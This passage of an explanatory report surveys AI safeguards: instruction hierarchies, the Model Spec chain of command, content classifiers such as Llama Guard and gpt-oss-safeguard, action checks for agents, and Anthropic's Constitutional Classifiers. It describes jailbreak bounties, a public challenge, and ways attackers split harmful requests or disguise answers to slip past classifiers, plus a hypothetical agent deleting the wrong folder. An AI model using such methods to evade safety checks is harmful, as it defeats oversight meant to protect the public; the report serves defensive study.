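Other researchers have continued to change the training method. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and treats breaches of the highest levels as more serious. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) uses training examples that are pairs of replies to two text-processing instructions. Ordinary programs carry out both instructions, so the examples do not depend on a language model doing the task correctly.

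### Authority in the Model Spec

OpenAI sets out who may instruct its models in the Model Spec, its public description of how they should behave. The 2024 version already gave developers precedence over users. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, about the early 2025 revision, ranks the platform (OpenAI itself) first, then developers, then users, and explains that developers and users can override most of the guidelines. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, each policy in the Spec and each instruction in a conversation has a level of authority under this system, which OpenAI calls the chain of command.

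On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company made this change because models taking more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The chain of command is now in the section on faithfulness. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it as OpenAI setting the boundaries, developers directing their applications within them, and users directing the model's work subject to both.

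Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the chain of command, the Spec's order of authority, "fundamentally unchanged". The highest level, called root, is still reserved for the Model Spec itself. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, while guidelines are weaker defaults that can be overridden even if no one mentions them. One principle, on controlling and communicating the side effects of the model's actions, moved from root to user level, a change Mowshowitz regrets.

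The new text gives more guidance on interpreting instructions. It explains at length that the model should follow both the letter and the spirit of a request, and adds that the model should not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden action. For the shop assistant, this could make the rule about orders less rigid. A customer who asks which size to buy next time is not strictly asking about an existing order, but the shop would almost certainly want the assistant to answer. More room for judgement also makes the assistant's behaviour harder to predict from the written rule.

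The Model Spec describes what OpenAI is aiming for. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's caution that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect" the spec.

### Persistent attackers and harmful orders from the top

Training makes breaches less likely but doesn't rule them out, because the model learns the ranking only as a tendency. Guo and colleagues hired 127 people to attack GPT-5-Mini and let them refine their attempts. Each combination of model and task carried a bounty, usually $510, shared among those who broke it. The attackers succeeded in 36.2% of their assignments against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. Adding a check in which the same model reviewed each reply for breaches lowered the rate to 7.1%. In a separate test, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against the finished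 GPT-5-Mini, which was kept fixed. The attacker rarely succeeded at first but steadily improved, though the review step slowed its progress considerably.

The ranking also depends on where a text appears, not on who wrote it. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, even a model that ranked its instructions perfectly would have given the attacker's pasted prompt the authority of a user message.

Better training on the hierarchy makes a model more likely to carry out harmful instructions from the highest-ranked role. In Guo and colleagues' formula, B₀ contains every possible reply, so that role's instructions take effect in full even if they are harmful. The same training helps when the instructions are good. With a safety policy in its system prompt, the trained GPT-5-Mini behaved unsafely in 0.7% of cases, compared with 6.6% for the original. But a model that follows a safety policy more closely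 because of the policy's rank will probably also follow a bad edit more closely, such as the one an xAI employee made to Grok's prompt in May 2025.

OpenAI's extra level gives some protection against deployers. The new Model Spec lists harmful developer instructions among the risks, and a root-level rule can overrule them. But training made no difference when system and developer instructions conflicted, the only kind of conflict in the table where this was so, and the model still failed to follow the higher-ranked rule about one time in seven. If OpenAI's own rules are at fault, no instruction ranks high enough to correct them, so protection has to come from the model's other safety training or from a check outside the model.

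## Llama Guard: a second model that checks the text

Even a chatbot trained to rank its instructions has to both answer the user and recognize when it shouldn't. Many deployers give part of the second task to a separate classifier, which labels the conversation but doesn't reply to it. If a user spends an hour drawing a chatbot into a role-play, the chatbot has to continue the role-play or break it off, while the classifier only has to decide whether a message or reply is harmful.

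A deployer can also update a separate classifier without retraining the main model, and can use it on the user's messages, the model's replies or both. Checking messages stops a harmful request before it reaches the main model. If the deployer checks replies instead, the model has a chance to handle a harmful request safely, and only harmful replies are blocked. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the documentation for the 2025 version of the company's classifier, reports that in some internal tests checking messages prevented more violations but led to more refusals.

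The separation is incomplete when the checker is also a language model, because it still processes text that an attacker may have written. Meta warns that prompt injection could work on it too.

### OpenAI's moderation service

OpenAI's Moderation endpoint, released in August 2022, was the forerunner of today's checkers. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe the model behind it in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. They took a small GPT model and replaced its last layer, which normally predicts the next token, with eight small networks that each score the text for one category. Five categories were broad: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The other three covered the most severe cases, such as hateful threats.

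Harmful text was rare. In a sample of user prompts, only 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. When the team picked texts from OpenAI's traffic at random, about 3.4% belonged in any of the categories. They therefore used the current version of the classifier to select texts that it rated as probably harmful or could not classify with confidence. About 40% of these texts were harmful, so the labellers had many more useful examples to work with.

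An early version scored the phrase "black women" by itself as hateful. To correct this kind of error, the team added 69,000 artificial examples, many of which used the same insult with a group of people in one sentence and with an object, such as a blanket, in another. This reduced the bias but did not remove it. Only about 5% of the training examples were in languages other than English.

### How Llama Guard works

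Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) argue in *Llama Guard* that existing moderation services were a poor fit for chatbots. The services applied the same test to messages from users and chatbots, although users mostly ask for information and chatbots mostly provide it. Each service also enforced its provider's fixed policy, ran only on the provider's servers and relied on a small model.

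Meta started from Llama2-7b, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and published the finished checker so that developers could run it and retrain it themselves. Its input has four parts: an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot, a list of harm categories with descriptions, the conversation, and the required output format. The original list had six categories:

- violence and hate
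- sexual content
- guns and illegal weapons
- controlled substances
- suicide and self-harm
- criminal planning

Llama Guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it adds the codes of the categories that the text violates. In Meta's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The correct verdict is "safe" for the user's message and "unsafe" for the chatbot's reply, which falls under the criminal planning category.

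The researchers built the training data from the opening messages of conversations that Anthropic had collected for its work on harmlessness. A Llama model wrote replies, some cooperative and some refusing, and Meta's in-house testers labelled both the messages and the replies. This produced 13,997 labelled pairs, and the team kept a quarter of them for testing. The categories were uneven, with 3,915 user messages about criminal planning and only 89 about self-harm.

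In some training examples, the researchers deleted the violated category from the list and changed the correct answer to "safe". This taught the model to apply only the categories it was given, so a deployer could replace Meta's list with another.

### Scores and thresholds

Llama Guard assigns a probability to "unsafe" as the first word of its answer, and a deployer can use that probability as a score. Commercial services use different scales. According to *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), OpenAI's service gives a number between 0 and 1, while Microsoft's Azure uses whole numbers from 0 to 7 and Google's Model Armor uses 0 to 3.

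The deployer chooses a threshold, the score at which the guardrail blocks or flags a text. Three measures describe the result:

- The detection rate, which researchers usually call recall, is the share of harmful texts that the checker flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags.
- Precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful texts but usually also flags more harmless ones. Inan and colleagues therefore compared checkers across all thresholds, using a measure that averages precision over the range of detection rates and gives a perfect checker a score of 1. Perspective, the third service they compared, was built to moderate online comments.

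| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI's service | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own, user messages | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's own, chatbot replies | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's 2022 test set | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat (real messages to a chatbot) | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard and OpenAI's service each did best on the test set that followed its own maker's rules. Llama Guard had a small lead on ToxicChat, which is the fairest comparison because none of the three checkers had been trained on it. Adding a few examples to Llama Guard's input raised its score on OpenAI's test set to 0.872, slightly above that of OpenAI's service. These results are out of date, as both companies have since released newer checkers.

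### One million messages

Precision depends on both the checker and how common harmful text is. Suppose 100 of the 1,000,000 messages a service handles are harmful, and its checker catches 95% of them. The table compares two false positive rates.

| | False positive rate 0.5% | False positive rate 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Harmful messages missed | 5 | 5 |
| Harmless messages flagged | about 5,000 | about 500 |
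| Precision | 1.9% | 16% |

With a false positive rate of 0.5%, more than 98% of flags are wrong, because the checker flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless messages. If flags go to human reviewers, they have to read about 5,100 messages to find 95 harmful ones. If flagged messages are blocked, about 5,000 harmless requests fail. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.05% removes nearly nine-tenths of the flags, though it doesn't catch any more harmful messages.

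If a share *p* of messages is harmful, the detection rate is *d* and the false positive rate is *f*, then precision = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). On a test set in which half the texts are harmful, the first checker would have a precision of 99.5%, so precision on such a test is a poor guide to precision on a service where harm is rare. The example's rate of harm, 0.01%, is somewhat lower than the 0.017% that Markov and colleagues found for hateful threats. At a rate of 0.01%, most flags can be correct only if the false positive rate is also below 0.01%.

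### Three cloud platforms

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the built-in guardrails of three large, unnamed cloud platforms. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in the shortcomings of built-in guardrails. In tests completed before 10 March 2025, Unit 42's researchers sent each platform 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 malicious ones, with the same language model behind each guardrail and every filter at its strictest setting. The table gives the results for the filters on incoming prompts.

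| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked, of 1,000 | Malicious prompts blocked, of 123 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (0.1%) | 65 (53%) |
| 2 | 6 (0.6%) | 112 (91%) |
| 3 | 131 (13.1%) | 114 (92%) |

Platform 3 caught two more malicious prompts than Platform 2 but blocked over twenty times as many harmless ones, including 95 mathematics questions. All six harmless prompts that Platform 2 blocked were requests to review computer code, so the rate of wrongly blocked prompts would probably be higher than 0.6% in a programming product.

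Platform 2 is close to the first checker in the worked example. Out of a million messages, 100 of them harmful, it would catch about 91 of the harmful ones and block about 6,000 harmless ones. Platform 1's rate is harder to interpret because one mistake in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 0.01% to about 0.5%, so a test of this size can barely distinguish the two checkers in the example.

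Unit 42 took the malicious prompts from a public collection, choosing ones that had already worked as jailbreaks. With the input filters switched off, the model itself refused 109 of the 123 prompts. The output filters stopped 9 of the 14 remaining responses on Platform 1, 13 on Platform 2 and 8 on Platform 3.

### Checkers that read a policy

Llama Guard 4, with a licence dated April 2025, has 12 billion parameters and accepts images as well as text. It has 14 categories, 13 of them from a list by the industry consortium MLCommons. On Meta's own English test set it caught 69% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones, a modest improvement on Llama Guard 3. Across seven other languages it caught 43% and wrongly flagged 3%. Meta cautions that judging text in categories such as defamation and elections can require up-to-date facts that the checker may not have.

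In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in versions of about 20 and 120 billion parameters. The model receives a written policy together with the text to be checked, reasons about how the policy applies, and then gives a verdict. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that a conventional classifier is not given the policy used to label its training data and has to infer it from thousands of examples. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a gaming forum could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating, and change it later by editing a paragraph. Llama Guard already allowed deployers to swap categories, but Meta had trained it on a single set of guidelines and it gave no reasoning.

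This flexibility doesn't guarantee accuracy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which the model applied several policies to each text and got credit only if it was right about all of them. The larger version scored 46.3%, GPT-5 in its reasoning mode scored 43.2%, and OpenAI's internal checker, Safety Reasoner, scored 52.2%. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

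Reasoning about every message is also slow and takes a lot of computation. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers that miss little, and sends only the texts they select to Safety Reasoner. In the worked example, a second check would process only about 5,100 messages instead of a million. If it cleared nine in ten of the wrong flags, it would cut them from 5,000 to 500. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computation in some of OpenAI's launches.

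Small checkers have become faster and more capable too. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a checker with 0.6 billion parameters that typically takes 14 milliseconds, compared with 72 for a rival with 8 billion. In a test by its developers, it missed 5% of harmful texts and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless ones, while the rival missed 10% and wrongly flagged 3%. NVIDIA's *nemotron-content-safety-reasoning-4b* describes a small checker that learned from explanations written by a larger model and can optionally reason before answering.

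### Comparing open checkers in 2026

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* notes that there is still no common standard for evaluating guardrail models. Artificial Analysis made this comparison with NVIDIA, whose own checkers were among those tested.

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, ran 14 open checkers on 79,331 texts, 55% of them harmful. They ranked the checkers by detection rate because they considered missing harmful text worse than flagging harmless text. The false positive rates, which can be calculated using their precision figures, considerably change how the checkers compare.

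| Checker | Harmful texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard, counting "controversial" as harmful | 84% | 46% |
| Qwen Guard, counting "controversial" as safe | 47% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 33% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version | 25% | 7% |

Alibaba's Qwen Guard ranked first, but it flagged nearly half of the harmless texts. It has a middle verdict, "controversial", which the researchers counted as harmful. Counting it as safe works like raising the threshold for flagging a text, and it removes most of Qwen Guard's lead over gpt-oss-safeguard.

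The test set also affects the ranking. Most of the labels came from Perspective's toxicity scores, so the test partly measured agreement with Perspective. Llama Guard 4 caught 81% of violent texts but only 12% of profanity, which is not among Meta's categories. The result for gpt-oss-safeguard also depends on the policy it was given.

Google's ShieldGemma erred in opposite directions on two tests. In Harsh and colleagues' comparison, it missed 55% of harmful texts and flagged about 12% of harmless ones. In *TRACE* (2026), which tested 18 checkers, the ShieldGemma models wrongly flagged harmless text much more often than they missed harmful text. PolyGuard-8B had the most balanced result on user prompts in *TRACE*, missing 9.6% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagging 9.1% of harmless ones. Deployers therefore have to test a checker on their own traffic and under their own rules.

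These averages don't measure how well a checker resists someone who keeps trying to get past it. Anthropic designed its Constitutional Classifiers, described in the next section, to resist that kind of persistent attack.

### Wording and consequences

A text checker suits a chatbot because any harm is in the words. Agents also act, and an action can do serious damage without any suspicious wording. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of a command that deletes all the files on a computer. Llama Guard's verdict would depend on the text around the command, not on whether the deletion is irreversible. Llama Guard could also flag harmless text, since programmers routinely write about "killing" processes.

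Most open checkers were not designed for checking the actions of agents. *AprielGuard* (2025) compares the model it introduces with five others, including Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, and lists only its own as covering jailbreaks of agents. Llama Guard 4 does have a category for abuse of code interpreters, which includes attempts to break out of a container, but that category does not cover an ordinary command run in the wrong folder.

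*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested Llama Guard on agents that control a robot or a simulated body. On harmless tasks, Llama Guard raised false alarms in 2.68% of cases when it checked the agent's inputs and in 18.39% when it checked the agent's plans.

An action check instead judges whether a proposed tool call is consistent with the user's task. A request to summarise meeting notes, for instance, gives an agent no reason to run a program from the internet. In *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026), five language models given the task and the proposed call caught 93.0–98.5% of malicious calls caused by injected instructions or poisoned documents, but they also blocked 3.2–37.7% of harmless calls.

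Here too, most blocks would be mistakes if attacks were rare. On the Chinese version of Ge's test, GPT-4o mini caught 93.0% of malicious calls and wrongly blocked 3.2% of harmless ones. At those rates, if one call in 100 were malicious, only about 23% of its blocks would be correct. The test was also limited because Ge's attackers did not adapt to the check and a language model wrote the test cases.

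Fixed rules can be more reliable where a deployer can state them precisely. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks tool calls against such rules. In simulated customer service tasks, it reduced the share of conversations with a violation from 2.0% to 0.0%. The task completion rate fell by 7.9 percentage points in retail and rose slightly in airline and telecom.

An action can be consistent with the task and still be unsafe. An agent asked to free up disk space may delete the wrong folder, and the deletion will still look like part of the job. The text of a delete command also doesn't show whether a backup exists. An action check therefore needs information about the system the command will run on, or a rule that a person must approve every deletion. Coding products such as Replit and Claude Code have tried this second approach in different forms.

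## Constitutional Classifiers: guardrails tested against determined attackers

Anthropic published its first Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks in the field of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets a model to answer nearly all the forbidden questions in a field in detail, which in effect gives the attacker a model without safeguards.

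The researchers were mainly worried about people with no scientific training. Making such a weapon takes many steps, and novices cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, so they need reliable, detailed help with most of the steps. Sharma and colleagues imagine an attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, and only partial information otherwise. If the steps are independent and each requires a detailed answer, the chance of completing N steps is 0.6^N, or about 0.6% for ten steps and 0.004% for twenty. A real attacker would have better odds, because they could retry a failed step or look up the answer elsewhere.

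Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had made a universal jailbreak the target, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would also expose a worrying gap. This objection matters most when an attacker already has expertise and is missing one step.

### From a written list to two classifiers

The method starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of allowed and forbidden content. For example, explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, while scaling up the production of restricted chemicals is forbidden. Listing allowed content helps keep the classifiers from flagging all chemistry.

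A language model without safety training then writes questions for every category on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers multiply these examples by translating and paraphrasing them, and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also have a model invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones, and they add harmless material from contractors to reduce false positives. To cover a new threat, the team edits the list and generates new examples. Unlike gpt-oss-safeguard, these classifiers learn the policy in training, so they need less compute to run but must be retrained when the policy changes.

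The first version used two classifiers. The input classifier reads the whole prompt and was trained to block openly harmful requests as well as attempts to agree on a code with the model. The output classifier reads the answer while the main model is still writing it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore read the answer as it appears instead of waiting for a check at the end.

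For an answer t of T tokens with the label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), training the output classifier minimises

L = λ·L_NTP + Σ L_BCE(y, p(y=1 | t₁…t_T′)), summed over T′ from 1 to T.

The sum penalises the classifier at every position for the gap between its estimate and the correct label for the whole answer. The other term, weighted by λ, keeps the classifier good at predicting text. In use, a single high score ends the answer, so the highest score so far matters more than the latest one. Training therefore starts with the score at each position and gradually switches to the running maximum.

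### Paid attackers and an automated test

Anthropic first had people attack a prototype. It invited 405 of about 800 applicants to a programme that offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and 183 of them took part actively. They had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions. A language model graded each answer against a list of points that an unguarded model typically included, and an answer counted if it was at least half as detailed as the unguarded model's. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

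None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five. Weaknesses in the grading also inflated some of the high scores, because a very long answer could earn points without being very useful.

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a mistake in the surrounding software, which sent participants up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had correctly flagged an answer.

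The prototype's main problem was that it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. A guardrail that blocked everything would have passed the test against attackers perfectly, so the prototype's result on that test is weak evidence about any version that a company could sell.

The researchers then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons, using smaller classifiers and a longer list of allowed content. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an automated test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. The success rate also stayed below 5% for attacks using techniques that the researchers had kept out of the training data.

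In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model. Sharma and colleagues also tried instructing Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as the classifier, but this stopped fewer attacks, refused more harmless requests and cost more.

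### The public challenge of February 2025

The automated attacks could not adapt to the classifiers, so the public challenge that followed was a harder test. From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the system and spent roughly 3,700 hours on it.

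For the first five days, nobody got past all eight questions. Four entrants did so on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Another's method was a borderline case, because it needed changes for some questions and the attacker had to supply parts of one answer. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a product it could investigate users who kept triggering them and retrain the classifiers against a new method. But a real attacker would not have to stop after a week.

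### Reading both sides of a conversation

Anthropic kept paying people to attack the original design, which used separate input and output classifiers. In 695,000 attempts, they found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning methods that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Four of these methods got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work.

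According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), many such attacks relied on each classifier seeing only part of the conversation. An attacker could split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only when read with the question.

These disguises also make the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. A would-be weapon maker would therefore get worse advice. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that weakens the model even less.

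In response, the researchers built an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the question as the model writes it. This roughly halved the rate at which attackers found high-risk vulnerabilities, but used 50% more compute than the original pair. To reduce the compute needed, they put a smaller classifier in front of it, as OpenAI does with Safety Reasoner. The smaller one sends about 10% of traffic to the exchange classifier and cannot block anything, so it can be oversensitive without annoying users.

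The final design replaces the small classifier with a probe, which reads the main model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes each token. The probe multiplies the activations by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, p = σ(Wᵀψ + b). Here ψ stands for the activations, W for the weights and b for a learned constant, while σ is a function that maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. Since the model has to compute the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

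The labels used to train the probe apply to whole exchanges, which causes a problem when two conversations begin with the same harmless question and only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for the shared beginning. The researchers instead averaged the probe's raw score over 16 tokens and weighted each position t in proportion to exp(z_t/τ), where z_t is the averaged score and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. Positions with low scores then count for very little in training, while a high score on harmless text counts heavily. The averaging also prevents a single odd token from stopping an answer.

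The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system gives their scores nearly equal weight. This works better than combining two separate classifiers, apparently because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. The table compares the four designs.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
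|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the saving in computation. Anthropic says the final system uses about 1% as much computation as running Claude Opus 4, down from 23.7% for the 2025 version. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the small 2025 sample. The 2025 design refused only 0.073% of traffic in the later comparison, which would make the drop about a third. The two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one.

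The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, less than half the time participants spent on the public challenge, and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The rounds of testing also used different protected models and, in part, different questions and rewards.

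Paid volunteers found no universal jailbreak for the third design in the table, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the programme found one, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### From weapons to cybersecurity

More capable models do not automatically resist jailbreaks better. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on universal jailbreaks, Davies reports only a weak correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance (R² = 0.097) and credits the progress so far to engineering work on safeguards.

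Anthropic first used the classifiers in a product in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. Its safety policy requires stronger protections for models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was such a model but applied the protections as a precaution. To back up the classifiers, it ran slower analysis of past conversations and rewarded people who reported jailbreaks. It also planned to retrain the classifiers on imitations of any jailbreak it found. According to its plan for the safeguards, Anthropic exempted some users from the blocking.

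Anthropic considerably widened the range of topics on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5. The model's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy its abilities into a competing model. When they flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is notified. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. Honest users lose less from a less capable answer than from a refusal, so a company that uses this arrangement can tolerate more false positives. Selected organisations that defend computer systems got the same underlying model without the cyber safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

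Outside attackers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in over 1,000 hours of testing before the launch. But according to Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute had already made progress towards one after brief testing. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) had earlier reported that the institute found every system it tested vulnerable to some form of bypass.

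A reported bypass led to the model's suspension three days after its launch. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

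Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) presents the bypass as minor. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It also says it deliberately sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" means a jailbreak can get past the classifiers without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic has an obvious interest in calling the bypass minor, but the comparison with weaker models is a reasonable test of whether it gave an attacker anything new.

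Anthropic trained another classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

The episode also showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It considers four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
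- how many different tasks it works on
- how easily someone can turn it into an attack
- how easily others can find it

If a jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, it rates 0 regardless of the other factors. One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw at that time would have been serious, but today it would rate 0 because every scanner can detect the flaw. The scale partly addresses Willison's 2025 objection, since a jailbreak that works on only a few tasks can still rate above 0.

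Anthropic has also loosened some safeguards. At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry questions to the older model, including harmless ones about health and schoolwork. An August update cut these handovers by about 85% in the company's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Versions of Fable released since then still have extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, but some evaluators and partners use models with reduced cyber safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

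### Thirty days of stored conversations

A classifier that examines one exchange at a time cannot detect that someone has sent hundreds of variations of the same request, or that several accounts are working on parts of one attack. To find these patterns, a company has to keep conversations long enough to compare them. But many business customers had chosen Anthropic's models on condition of zero data retention, under which the provider discards prompts and answers after analysing them.

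Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required those customers to accept 30 days of storage to use Fable 5 or models of similar capability. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days, except for flagged conversations and data it must keep by law.

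Many customers still objected, particularly in regulated industries. Some handle legally privileged documents or drug-safety reports that only certain people may see. Others would have had to change contracts and notify their own customers that another company was storing their data.

In September 2026, Anthropic proposed a different arrangement, developed with more than 100 customers. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that customers can keep the data in their own cloud storage and encrypt it with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems still search recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen passwords, but they send any warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, according to The Stack.

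The proposal shifts work and responsibility to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer's security team must now handle the warnings. This should work well when an outsider steals an employee's login, because the customer is the victim and has a strong reason to act. The safeguard is weaker if the people responsible for the misuse also control the response to the warnings.

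Anthropic planned to introduce the system in stages from the autumn. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention. For those customers, Anthropic temporarily gave up comparing conversations, which it had described as necessary for detecting the most sophisticated misuse.

### What the classifiers leave uncovered

The classifiers screen only for the kinds of harm their developers chose. Anthropic did not design Opus 4's protections to stop jailbreaks that were not universal, single facts that anyone could look up, or help with other crimes. Fable 5's cyber classifiers likewise exclude fraud and scams without malware or hacking, although Anthropic has separate classifiers for some excluded topics.

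Adding topics to the list can block legitimate requests, as the biology questions showed. The same request can come from a student, a doctor or an attacker, and the text often doesn't show which, so a more accurate classifier would not solve this problem. For cybersecurity, Anthropic intends to block some routine professional work, such as testing a company's defences by attacking them, until it has better ways to give access only to people it can trust.

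An attacker can also split a harmful project into requests that each seem innocent. Most of the steps are ordinary, so a classifier may have nothing to flag if the attacker asks about each one separately and doesn't mention the purpose. Some participants in Anthropic's first programme tried this. Stored conversations can help a company connect the requests, but if the attacker spreads them across several companies' models, each company sees only its own share.

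The classifiers are separate from the model's weights (its parameters), so a thief who copied Claude's weights could run the model without them. For this reason, the protections that Anthropic introduced with Opus 4 included more than 100 security controls. One, an egress control, limits how fast data can leave the systems where the weights are stored. Because the weights are very large, copying them at a restricted speed would take a long time and give Anthropic a better chance of noticing.

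That defence is irrelevant to models whose developers publish the weights. A developer can release a checker such as Llama Guard alongside the model, but anyone who runs the model on their own machine can leave the checker out. They can remove a probe just as easily. Although it reads the model's activations, it is a separate calculation that the model does not need to write an answer.

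## EchoLeak and CaMeL: instructions hidden in what an assistant reads

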